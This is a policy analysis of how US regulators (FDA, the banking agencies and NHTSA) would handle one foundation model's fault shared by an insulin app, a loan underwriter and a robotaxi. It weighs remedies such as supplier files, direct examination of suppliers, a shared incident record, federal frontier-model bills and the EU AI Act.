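Each agency looks for failures among the products it regulates. This works well when products regulated by different agencies have little in common, but a device maker, a bank and a carmaker can now build on the same model and inherit the same fault.

A hypothetical supplier licenses a general-purpose model that handles text, speech and images to three companies. A device maker uses it in an app that advises people with type 2 diabetes on their next insulin dose. A bank uses it to read applicants' documents and recommend whether to approve personal loans. A carmaker adapts it to drive robotaxis.

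Suppose the model occasionally reads a 3 as an 8 in a poorly lit image, and nobody has noticed. A patient photographs a glucose meter that shows 130, but the app reads 180 and recommends too much insulin. The bank's system reads a monthly income of $3,200 as $8,200 and recommends a loan the applicant can't afford. A robotaxi reads a temporary 30 mph sign in a freeway work zone as 80 and doesn't slow down.

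### How close real products come

UpDoc is the real product most like the insulin adviser, although its language model doesn't set the dose. According to Innolitics, the trade press reported in 2024 that UpDoc used several companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and models from Google. The FDA summary of the cleared product doesn't name a model, so outsiders can't tell which one patients now talk to.

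A more independent product is in development. UpDoc (2026) announced in September that ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead work on an autonomous clinical AI system. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have joined the project.

Other cleared devices have less certain links to foundation models. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists DeepHealth's Saige-Dx, which looks for signs of cancer in mammograms. DeepHealth has announced a partnership to build on another company's medical foundation model, but this doesn't prove that the cleared version of Saige-Dx contains that model. The device's public summary uses only generic language.

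An FDIC official told Congress that banks use AI in underwriting, for example to summarize information about loan applicants, according to Tandem's *What Are the Regulators Saying About Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a software vendor's blog. A loan officer who reads only the summary may act on its mistakes, even if the AI doesn't recommend a decision. In routine questions about AI, OCC and Federal Reserve examiners have asked banks to map its use in higher-risk areas such as lending, according to The Daily Record (2026). They have also asked about subcontractors and whether banks have "kill switches".

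Fischer reports that Nvidia has released a family of open models for driving that combine vision, language and step-by-step reasoning. Any developer can build on them, so several carmakers could end up using the same underlying model. Researchers have also adapted a general-purpose model for driving. *EMMA* (2024), by Jyh-Jing Hwang and colleagues at Waymo, describes an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini. The model could process only a few camera frames at a time and didn't use lidar, the laser sensors on Waymo's cars.

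Google's models have appeared in a diabetes company's early technology and in a driving experiment. No public record shows a single version of a model doing all three jobs in the hypothetical, and driving is the furthest of the three from ordinary use.

### Who has to prove what

The three deployers in the hypothetical have very different duties, but in every case the duties before launch fall on the deployer.

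| | Insulin adviser | Loan underwriter | Driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for it | Device maker | Bank | Carmaker |
| Evidence before use | Shows FDA that the finished app is safe and effective | Chooses its own controls and submits nothing | Certifies that the car meets standards that don't test the driving |
| Duties afterwards | Reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Gives refused applicants reasons and answers examiners' questions | Reports certain crashes and recalls defective vehicles |
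| What the supplier must submit before use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Suppose the device maker finds the misread digits while testing its app on photographs of meters. It adds a screen that asks patients to confirm the number, records the risk in its files and submits the app to FDA. It has no duty to warn the bank or the carmaker, and may not know that they use the same model. FDA generally can't publish the test results because they are confidential business information, so the bank and the carmaker would have to find the fault themselves.

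### Reviewing the model itself

None of the agencies would review the model separately from the products that use it. The FDA reviews the finished device, the banking agencies' guidance excludes generative models, and NHTSA has no standard for any driving software.

In its August discussion paper, FDA suggested a way to learn more about the models inside devices. A model's supplier could voluntarily submit a "Foundation Model Device Master File", and device makers could refer to it, with permission, in their own applications. According to Hall Render, the file might include the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups of patients and the supplier's commitments about updates. FDA would keep the file confidential, and accepting it would not clear the model for any medical use.

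In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to FDA's files on drug ingredients. The maker of a gel capsule may not want to tell a drug company how it makes the capsule, but FDA needs to know when it reviews a drug that uses it. The comparison is helpful, but a capsule maker's business is supplying drug companies, and it loses those customers if FDA can't review its product, while medical devices may be a tiny part of a model supplier's business. FDA acknowledges, in aRemark quoted by Innolitics, that suppliers may have "limited incentive to disclose", and asks what would make the file worthwhile.

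A master file could save several device makers from answering the same questions about one model. It would do little for the bank or the carmaker, because their regulators wouldn't normally see it.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies advise banks to consider the combined risk of models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods, since one error could affect them all. But the advice covers only the models within a single bank.

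### The supplier as a maker of device components

FDA can have authority over a supplier that submits nothing to it. The Act's definition of a device includes components, and FDA's regulations define a component to include software intended for use in a finished device. A supplier that adapts its model for the insulin app under contract would have trouble denying that it intended this use. If the device maker instead opened an online account and paid by the month, the supplier could argue that it never intended a medical use. It could also argue that a model running on its own servers is a service, not a component.

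Even if the model is a component, FDA exempts its supplier from most routine duties. According to *§ 820.1 Scope* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the quality system rules don't apply to component makers, though FDA encourages them to consider the rules. The eCFR's *§ 807.65 Exemptions for device establishments* also exempts many component makers from registering with the agency. It does the same for makers of general purpose articles, such as laboratory equipment, if they don't promote them for medical uses.

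FDA's *CPG Sec. 300.100 Inspection of Manufacturers of Device Components* (1987) states that FDA can inspect every maker of device components, including those exempt from registration. The agency issued this policy because some companies had confused exemption from registration with exemption from inspection. The policy also limits the registration exemption for component makers to companies that sell the components only to other manufacturers and make nothing else with a health care application. A supplier that also offers the public a health chatbot might not qualify, and would then have to rely on the exemption for general purpose articles.

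FDA could therefore send inspectors to the supplier, but they would have few rules to enforce there. The agency has more influence through the device maker. Its quality rules incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, which requires device makers to evaluate their suppliers. Where applicable, the device maker must also get the supplier's written agreement to give notice of relevant changes before making them, so a supplier's refusal to sign creates a compliance problem for the device maker.

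### The supplier as a bank's contractor

The banking agencies have a more direct power. Under the Bank Service Company Act, which dates from 1962, an agency can regulate and examine certain services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise" as if the bank performed them itself (U.S. Code, 2010). These services include sorting checks and "statistical, or similar functions", which could well describe estimating whether a borrower will repay.

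The agencies already use this power to examine large technology providers. But Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025) notes that regulators have traditionally held the bank responsible for its vendors. In November 2025 the OCC asked for comments on community banks' dealings with technology providers, including AI providers, and on whether to share its examination reports on providers with more of the banks it regulates. Covington observes that the OCC would have to consider whether such plans amount to examining particular services or to regulating technology companies more broadly.

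That distinction is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Examiners could ask how the supplier handles the bank's loan applications and how often the model misreads pay slips. To find out why it misreads them, they might need to examine the model's training, which the supplier did for all its customers.

Banks have asked for more help with these suppliers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026), a report by four industry groups on managing outside vendors, says nearly all financial institutions rely on a few cloud companies and foundation model developers. A bank often can't get development data or test results from them, and it can't credibly threaten to switch suppliers. The groups want the agencies to accept reports about vendors that refuse to provide information, and perhaps use them when deciding which vendors to examine.

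The groups don't recommend relying on the Act immediately. Participants at their roundtable said that examiners are in short supply and that it's unclear which vendors the Act covers. They also weren't sure that an agency could issue a matter requiring attention directly to a technology company. The groups reply that these are mostly questions of priority. More than 4,000 banking organizations already have to check their vendors, with less bargaining power than the agencies have, and there are only a handful of major model suppliers.

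The groups also want the agencies to confirm that a bank has to manage only the vendors it has contracts with, which could leave the supplier with less scrutiny. Suppose the bank buys its underwriting tool from a software firm, which pays for access to the supplier's model. Under the proposal, the bank could check whether the software firm manages its subcontractors well, but wouldn't have to examine the supplier. This is reasonable if the agencies examine the supplier themselves. If they don't, the software firm may be the only company that scrutinizes the supplier, and it may be much smaller than the bank.

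The CFPB's power over the supplier depends on how closely the supplier works with the lender. The U.S. Code defines a "service provider" as anyone who provides a material service to a lender in connection with a consumer financial product, including by helping to design or operate it. The definition excludes a company that provides only "a support service of a type provided to businesses generally".

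A supplier that gives the bank the same access it sells to shops and law firms has a good case for this exception. But if the supplier's engineers train the model on the bank's loan records and help set the approval criteria, they are helping to design the loan product. That would make the supplier a service provider, and it could itself break the law. FBT Gibbons' *Service Provider Liability Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act* describes a 2021 case in which the Bureau alleged that a company serving credit-repair businesses knew its customers were breaking telemarketing law and encouraged them.

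Other agencies enforce consumer law against banks with assets of $10 billion or less, but a separate section of the U.S. Code lets the Bureau supervise a company that provides services to a substantial number of these banks. The Bureau may not have the staff or the inclination to examine a model supplier, however.

### The supplier as a maker of vehicle equipment

Vehicle law has the clearest rule for a faulty part that several manufacturers use. The carmaker is responsible for everything in the car when it leaves the factory, but the part's maker is also legally a manufacturer of motor vehicle equipment. Under NHTSA's recall regulation, if a defective part came in vehicles from more than one manufacturer, the part's maker and each vehicle manufacturer must report the defect. If only one carmaker used the part, a report from either company is enough.

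The Takata air bag recall shows how this can work. Takata supplied inflators to many carmakers, and some inflators exploded with enough force to kill people. In 2015 Takata agreed to declare them defective, and the carmakers then had to repair their own vehicles. NHTSA coordinated the repairs, which a single carmaker investigating one death could not have done. The repairs eventually covered about 67 million air bags in the United States.

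It's less certain that a general-purpose model counts as a part. An inflator arrives at the factory finished, whereas a carmaker may retrain a model on its own driving data enough to change its behavior substantially. If the carmaker downloaded an open model, the supplier might not know it was in a car. NHTSA addressed its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes to developers of driverless systems, so it clearly deals with companies that write driving software. In the hypothetical, though, the carmaker is the developer, and the supplier wouldn't necessarily have received the letter.

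The supplier's duty to report would also begin only once it knew of the defect and its connection to safety. A supplier may know that its model sometimes misreads digits without knowing that this can make a car misread speed limits.

### When the model changes or fails

If the supplier updates its model, the insulin app and the bank's system could change the same day, because both send their requests to the supplier's servers. A driving system can't wait for an answer from a distant data center, so the carmaker stores a copy of the model in the car, and that copy changes only when the carmaker replaces it.

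This protects the car from a bad update but can also keep it from getting a good one. Suppose the supplier discovers that the model misreads digits and corrects the version on its servers. The insulin app and the bank's system improve immediately, perhaps without either company noticing. The robotaxis continue to misread signs until the carmaker learns of the problem, retrains its software and installs the new version. The supplier may have no duty to tell the carmaker why it changed the model unless the contract requires a warning or the supplier recognizes a vehicle defect.

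Whether products based on one model share faults depends partly on how their makers adapt it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. The results were mixed for systems built for different tasks from one foundation model, and the method of adaptation made a large difference. The insulin app and the bank's system use the model almost unchanged, so they are more likely to share a fault with each other than with the heavily retrained driving software.

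Using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee different errors either. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

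Both studies used standard tests, so they don't show how often real products fail together. Faults in a supplier's own systems are a simpler case. The 2025 faults in Anthropic's systems, for example, could have affected customers using Claude in any industry.

### Two cases are easier to notice than one

Separate records make it harder to find a second case of the same error. A company may put a strange error down to bad luck the first time, but it is more likely to investigate if it sees the same error twice in a month.

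Suppose the misreading happens once in every 50,000 uses, and each of the three deployers has 50,000 uses a month. Each can expect an average of one case a month, but the actual number varies by chance. If the cases are independent, the Poisson distribution describes this variation. With an average of λ cases, the formula is:

probability of two or more cases = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

For one deployer, λ is 1 and the probability is 26 percent. If all three combine their records, λ is 3 and the probability rises to 80 percent. The table also covers a total closer to 100,000 uses, spread over twenty small companies.

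| | Three deployers with 50,000 uses each | Twenty deployers with 5,000 uses each |
|---|---|---|
| Average cases per deployer | 1 | 0.1 |
| A particular deployer sees two or more | 26% | 0.5% |
| At least one deployer sees two or more | 60% | 9% |
| The combined records contain two or more | 80% | 59% |

The three large deployers gain less than the first comparison suggests, since there is already a 60 percent chance that at least one of them will see two cases, and it could then warn the supplier. Small companies gain far more, because it's unlikely that any of them would see the fault twice in a month.

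The calculation assumes that the fault is equally common in all the products and that people notice and report every case. If they notice only one case in ten, the chance of finding two in the three deployers' combined records falls from 80 to 4 percent.

It also assumes that someone can recognize the faults as the same, which is the hardest condition to meet. The device maker might record a blurred photograph and a patient with low blood sugar. The bank might suspect a forged pay slip, because the income in its system doesn't match the document. The carmaker might blame an outdated map for the speeding. An investigator could connect the three only by comparing the original images, the model's output and the version in use.

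The regulators don't collect that information in one place, and they would never learn of some of these cases. The device maker would report an injury to FDA, but the carmaker wouldn't have to report a robotaxi that sped through a work zone without crashing. The bank has no general duty to report a misread pay slip. If examiners found the mistake, confidentiality rules would usually prevent them from telling the other two companies. No reporting rule specifically requires a deployer to name the general-purpose model behind its product.

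The supplier is best placed to connect the problems, since all three deployers might complain to it. But its contracts may forbid it from keeping or reading customers' data, and an engineer who receives three vague complaints from different industries has little reason to think they are related.

### When no sector regulator is responsible

Suppose a fourth company builds the same model into a phone app that reads text aloud for people with poor eyesight. A user with diabetes points the phone at a glucose meter and hears "180" instead of "130". The company makes no medical claims, lends no money and doesn't make cars, so the app may not be covered by any of the three groups of regulators. Other authorities can still act, but mostly after the harm has happened.

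The Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers the app's maker and the supplier but not banks. If the company advertised that the app never misreads a number, the claim would be deceptive. Without such a claim, the commission would have to prove unfairness, meaning substantial harm that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of this general ban.

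The commission can also demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. No agency routinely asks model suppliers how they track similar failures across customers in different industries, but the commission could use this power to do so.

The commission has become more reluctant to hold a supplier responsible for what its customers do. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to post false reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025.

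State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, which often allow penalties for a first violation. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarized patients' records for hospital staff. The state alleged that the company had made misleading claims about how rarely its product invented information. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about the product's risks. Texas relied on existing law, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest.

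A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. It covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so developers wouldn't have to report an occasional misread digit under it.

An injured person can also sue. Under a widely used legal rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the claim proceed against Google as well as the chatbot's maker, because she had alleged that Google took part in integrating its technology into the product. The parties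 later settled, so no jury decided the claim.

A lawsuit can force a supplier to hand over internal records, including complaints about similar failures in other products. Those records could link a failure in the insulin app to one in the robotaxi when no regulator has made the connection. But this happens only after someone is hurt and sues. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would help the patient or a road worker struck by the car much more than an applicant who received the wrong loan.

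### How much the deployer can be responsible for

There is a good case for placing most of the responsibility on deployers. The harm from a misread digit depends on what the product does with it. The insulin app could ask the patient to confirm the reading, the bank could compare income with deposits, and the car could check the sign against the limits of nearby roads. Testing the model alone would reveal its error rate but not whether these safeguards work. A supplier with thousands of customers also could not foresee every use of its model. If regulators approved the model itself, some deployers might test their own products less.

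This argument largely justifies the lack of a separate review of the model. Three good reviews of three finished products would protect people better than one review of their common component. The bank's and the carmaker's finished products aren't reviewed before use, but that would also be true if each company had built its own model. The reading app has no sector regulator because of how the law defines medical devices, and sharing a model with other products doesn't change this.

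The argument is less convincing when the deployer depends on the supplier for information or for a stable product. A large bank may persuade the supplier to answer its questions, but a startup with a medical app probably can't. The startup is still fully responsible to FDA for a model it can't inspect, and if the supplier withdraws the version the startup tested, its only safe choice may be to take the app offline. Regulators have some power over the supplier in each sector, but outside vehicle recalls they have mostly relied on deployers to influence suppliers. When a deployer has no influence, holding it responsible gives the supplier little reason to change.

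Making deployers responsible doesn't solve the problem of separate reports. Each of the three companies could investigate every complaint it receives and still have only a 26 percent chance of seeing two cases in a month. A company could find the fault by testing thousands of badly lit images, but only if it thought to try them. Another company that uses the model could warn it what to test for, but no rule now ensures that it gets such a warning.

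## Proposals for closing the gaps

The misread digit goes unnoticed because the companies that use the model know little about it and nobody compares their records. Proposals range from tighter rules for companies that use models to a new federal regulator for those that develop them.

### Stronger sector rules and contracts

The smallest change would leave responsibility with deployers and fill the gaps in each agency's rules. The banking agencies could extend their model risk guidance to language models that help decide on loans. NHTSA could finish its driving standard, and FDA could specify the tests a device maker must run before accepting a new version of a supplier's model. The agencies could do most of this under existing statutes.

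Several groups support keeping to sector law but disagree about how strict it should be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and model suppliers, wants established device law to determine a product's class and route to market. It warns the FDA against letting the proposed risk grid become "a de facto new classification system". Health care providers want device makers held responsible for performance, and state attorneys general want banking regulators to stop excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

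Agencies could also require deployers to obtain certain terms from their suppliers. Health privacy law already works this way. A hospital may not let a cloud company store patients' records until the company signs an agreement with terms set by federal rules, including a duty to report breaches. Because every clinic has to ask for these terms, large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer a standard agreement, which gives small clinics terms they could not have negotiated themselves.

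A similar rule for models could require suppliers to report known faults and give notice before they change or retire a version. Notice of 200 days would cover the median FDA review of 142 days and leave a device maker about two months for testing. If the supplier discovered the misread digits, it would have to warn the device maker, the bank and the carmaker, because each would have the same clause in its contract.

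Under these terms, the supplier would have to keep old versions running on expensive computers and would probably charge its customers for this. Deployers would also repeat much of each other's work. If 300 companies each spent $100,000 testing how well the same model reads numbers, they would spend $30 million in total.

The main objection is that a model supplier can refuse to sign an agreement. Hospitals are valuable customers for cloud companies, but a model supplier may earn so little from medical devices that it would rather forbid medical use than sign. A device maker could switch to an open model, but then it might have no supplier to warn it of faults.

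Stricter rules may also drive developers toward products that no sector regulator covers. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Contracts also wouldn't help anyone discover a fault in the first place, because a supplier can report only the faults it knows about.

### Supplier files

FDA's proposed foundation model master files would give the agency information about a supplier's model that a device maker can't get. Hall Render notes that the model can determine when a device refuses a question, how it formats an answer and which version is running, but the device maker has limited access to the details. The files would use FDA's master file program, which already holds confidential information about materials and components.

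Under that program, the supplier sends its file to FDA, which neither approves nor rejects it. The supplier then gives a device maker a letter that allows FDA to consult the file when it reviews the maker's product. If reviewers find a problem in the file, they raise the details with the supplier and tell the device maker only that the file is deficient.

Suppose the supplier discloses in its file that the model reads numbers poorly in dim light. An FDA reviewer could ask the maker of the insulin app to test it on dim photographs. But because the maker can't read the file, it would learn of the weakness only after designing the app. A detailed model card, which describes a model's uses, test results and limitations, would help the maker more. Covington says suppliers might use model cards to give FDA the information. They could give their customers the same cards.

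Suppliers have several reasons not to volunteer this information. A file that lists known failures could help an injured patient's lawyer, and it would weaken the supplier's argument that it never intended its model for medical use, which is its best defense against being treated as a maker of device components. Trade secrets are also a concern. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, cited them in June when it objected to the audits and data sharing in a draft AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

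The FDA could offer faster reviews to device makers whose suppliers have filed documentation, or require more testing from those whose suppliers haven't. Either policy would give device makers a reason to choose well-documented models, but would have less effect on suppliers that give little thought to their medical customers.

Banks would need a different arrangement because they don't submit their models to anyone. The closest equivalent is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a technology vendor's security and other controls for customers to read in confidence. A similar report on a model's tests, known faults and update policy would go directly to the bank's validators, who need it most.

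NHTSA would have few occasions to use a file, since most vehicles need no approval. It could accept one with an exemption application, such as Zoox's, or request one during a defect investigation. The file would add little if the carmaker developed its own model, because NHTSA can already question the carmaker.

One file could in principle serve all these agencies, but federal law generally bars FDA from sharing trade secrets with agencies outside its own department. The supplier would therefore have to consent to the sharing or file separately with each agency.

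Files would cost much less than a full review of each model, but they would go out of date. If a supplier releases a new version every two months, it will have released two more by the end of a 142-day device review. A voluntary program would also attract the suppliers with the least to hide. The program is worth having because it would be convenient for device makers, but FDA can't rely on it to find the worst models.

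### Direct examination of suppliers

Examiners could instead visit the supplier. Bank regulators already do this with the technology companies that process payments and keep accounts for many banks. The agencies examine the largest of these companies jointly and share the reports with client banks, so thousands of banks don't each have to inspect the same systems.

The European Union has a newer version for its financial sector, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, financial supervisors named 19 technology providers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can inspect these providers and make recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

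An American team from the banking agencies, FDA and NHTSA could examine the major model suppliers in the same way. It could check how a supplier tests updates, which customers it warns about faults and whether anyone compares complaints from different industries. In the hypothetical, the team might find three complaints about misread digits in three customer service files.

The four banking trade groups described earlier support part of this idea. The work would involve few companies, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. The banking agencies could use their existing powers to begin with services to banks, but Congress would probably have to authorize an examination covering a supplier's customers in every sector.

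The government would have difficulty recruiting examiners because people who understand these models could earn far more at the companies they would examine. A favorable report might also make deployers less careful, as an approval of the model might. The agencies could reduce this risk by limiting the report to the supplier's procedures and still requiring tests of the finished product.

### A common incident record

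In 1974, two airlines without a shared record of incidents made the same mistake. That fall, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood the approach instructions and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report dangerous events, including ones that caused no harm. NASA removes identifying details before publishing a report, and it sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

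A similar record for AI would let the device maker, the bank and the carmaker report images that their models misread to one office. Each report would need the model's name and version, the kind of input, the wrong output and, if possible, the original image. Staff could then look for repeated faults and warn the supplier and its other customers.

If reports are sorted with too little detail, the office can miss a problem. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a month and sorts them into 500 broad categories, such as "misread image". Each category gets 20 reports on average, so three more about misread digits won't stand out.

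If staff sort the reports into 50,000 narrow categories by model version, input and error, an average category gets only 0.2 reports a month, so three in one month are unusual. The misreading adds an average of three reports a month if the companies notice and report every case. Under the Poisson formula used earlier, its category then has a 62 percent chance of reaching three in a given month. If ordinary reports are spread evenly, about 57 other categories would also reach three or more each month by chance. Staff would have to check two or three false leads every working day, which a small office could manage.

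In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a broader system that combines mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. Voluntary reporting could start without a new law, as it did in aviation. Congress would have to pass a law to require reports from every industry or to protect reports from use in lawsuits.

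The aviation comparison is weakest on incentives. A pilot who reports a mistake gets protection from a likely penalty, but a bank that misread a pay slip faces no penalty for staying quiet, and a customer's lawyer might use its report against it. A voluntary office would therefore need to offer companies something in return, such as early access to warnings about the models they use. Even so, this remedy deals most directly with the failure to connect similar faults, and it would be inexpensive to try.

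### A regulator of model developers

As of December 2026, Congress has three main proposals for regulating the developers of the most advanced models. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced draft text for the SAFE AI Act on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3.

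*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table's last column is an inference about what FDA, the banking agencies and NHTSA could gain.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main control | Possible gain for a sector regulator |
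|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | A federal office that knows the main developers and receives reports of severe incidents |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organizations | Approval before release | Advance warning of new models, if Commerce shares it |
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards and power to block release | Federal staff who can test a model directly, and a supplier with more to lose from its faults |

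The *FRONTIER Act* would probably help sector regulators least. Its July version required developers to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to Capitol Releases. But that version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. A misread digit could kill a patient, bankrupt a borrower and injure a road worker, and the harm would still be far below that threshold.

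The July version also covered only the largest models. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-sixteenth of the threshold. Such a model could easily be good enough to read glucose meters, and thousands of companies might use it.

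MONITOR's approval requirement could help device makers prepare for a new model. If Commerce told FDA about an application, FDA could ask device makers whether their products would switch to the new model. The benefit would be much smaller if the requirement covered only major releases, because a minor update can also change how a device behaves.

SAFE AI would help sector regulators the most. Its evaluators could test a problem that FDA or NHTSA had found, although they would probably spend most of their time on more extreme dangers. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A road worker struck by the robotaxi might have a claim, which would give the supplier a financial reason to look for misread signs. It's less clear whether a bad loan recommendation would count as such an action.

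In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups called for independent evaluations and mandatory standards set by government. FRONTIER as revised wouldn't meet the second demand. Its supporters prefer flexibility. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that licensed private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than the government and can change their methods as the technology changes.

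In its review of an OpenAI proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few frontier labs, the government could evaluate models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private verifiers. It also warns that evaluations depend on the evaluator's capacity. Under the proposal, a federal center would test models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could go ahead if the center missed a deadline. An understaffed center would therefore provide little protection.

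A new regulator could also weaken the existing ones. A draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October would effectively leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Any law that creates a model regulator should state that FDA can still act against an insulin app and NHTSA against a robotaxi, even if Commerce has approved the model each one uses.

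Delay is another drawback. Most of SAFE AI's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills not passed by then.

For sector regulators, the most useful addition to any of these bills would be a duty to share information. If the Commerce Department learned that a model misreads digits, it would have to tell the agencies that regulate the industries using that model. Without that duty, even a well-staffed model regulator could find the fault, and a bank using the model might not hear about it.

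### The European Union's division of duties

The EU's AI Act combines several of these remedies. It puts duties on suppliers of general-purpose models and stricter duties on companies that use AI for certain sensitive purposes, and it leaves vehicles mainly to vehicle law. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

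| Subject | Treatment under the Act | Application date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Supplier documents the model and informs companies that build on it | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones |
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk rules | December 2, 2027, delayed from August 2, 2026 |
| AI medical devices that need outside assessment | High-risk rules alongside device law | August 2, 2028, delayed from August 2, 2027 |
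| Vehicles | Mainly through vehicle approval law | No direct date for the high-risk rules |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two new dates for high-risk systems. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The amendments did not change that date, according to ComplexDiscovery. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

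The supplier must give downstream companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the model's intended tasks, the inputs it accepts and information about its training data. Some open models are exempt. Suppliers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to answer further requests for such information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. In the hypothetical, the insulin app's maker could therefore ask how well the model reads photographs without first negotiating a special contract with the supplier.

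Suppliers of the largest models must also evaluate them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. A single death or serious injury can be a serious incident, so the AI Office might hear about the patient who took too much insulin, but probably not about a misreading that someone caught in time.

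When the high-risk rules apply, a bank that builds a loan underwriter on the model will have to manage its risks, test its accuracy, keep records and provide for human oversight. It will also need a written agreement with the supplier covering the information and technical help it needs. Responsibility stays with the company that chooses the sensitive use, but the law obliges the supplier to help. This is the part of the European system most worth copying in the United States, because it deals with the deployer's weak bargaining position without requiring separate approval of the model for each use.

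The EU still relies on sector law for vehicles. A robotaxi's maker must satisfy the authority that approves vehicle types, and the EU is to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a similar approach for medical devices in a separate revision of device law.

It is not yet clear that the Act works better than American oversight. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and the rules for credit scoring are still a year away. Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission described its plan to delay them as part of an effort to simplify EU digital law. The delays reduce the immediate burden on companies, but European loan applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protections.

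The table matches each gap with the remedy that deals with it most directly. Several remedies could start under current law and expand later.

| Gap | Remedy | New federal legislation needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank guidance leaves out language models that help decide on loans | Stronger sector rules | No |
| No federal standard tests driving software | Stronger sector rules | No |
| Suppliers change or retire models at short notice | Required contract terms | No for many deployers; yes to bind suppliers directly |
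| FDA and device makers lack facts about the model | Supplier files and model cards | No if voluntary; yes for a general duty on suppliers |
| Nobody examines how a supplier handles faults across industries | Direct examination | No for services to banks; yes for all sectors together |
| Nobody connects the same fault in different products | Common incident record | No if voluntary; yes for compulsory reports from every industry |
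| Suppliers have little reason to fix faults that mainly hurt other companies' customers | Developer liability, as in SAFE AI | Yes |
| Some products, such as the reading app, have no sector regulator | Regulator of model developers, though only for models it covers | Yes |
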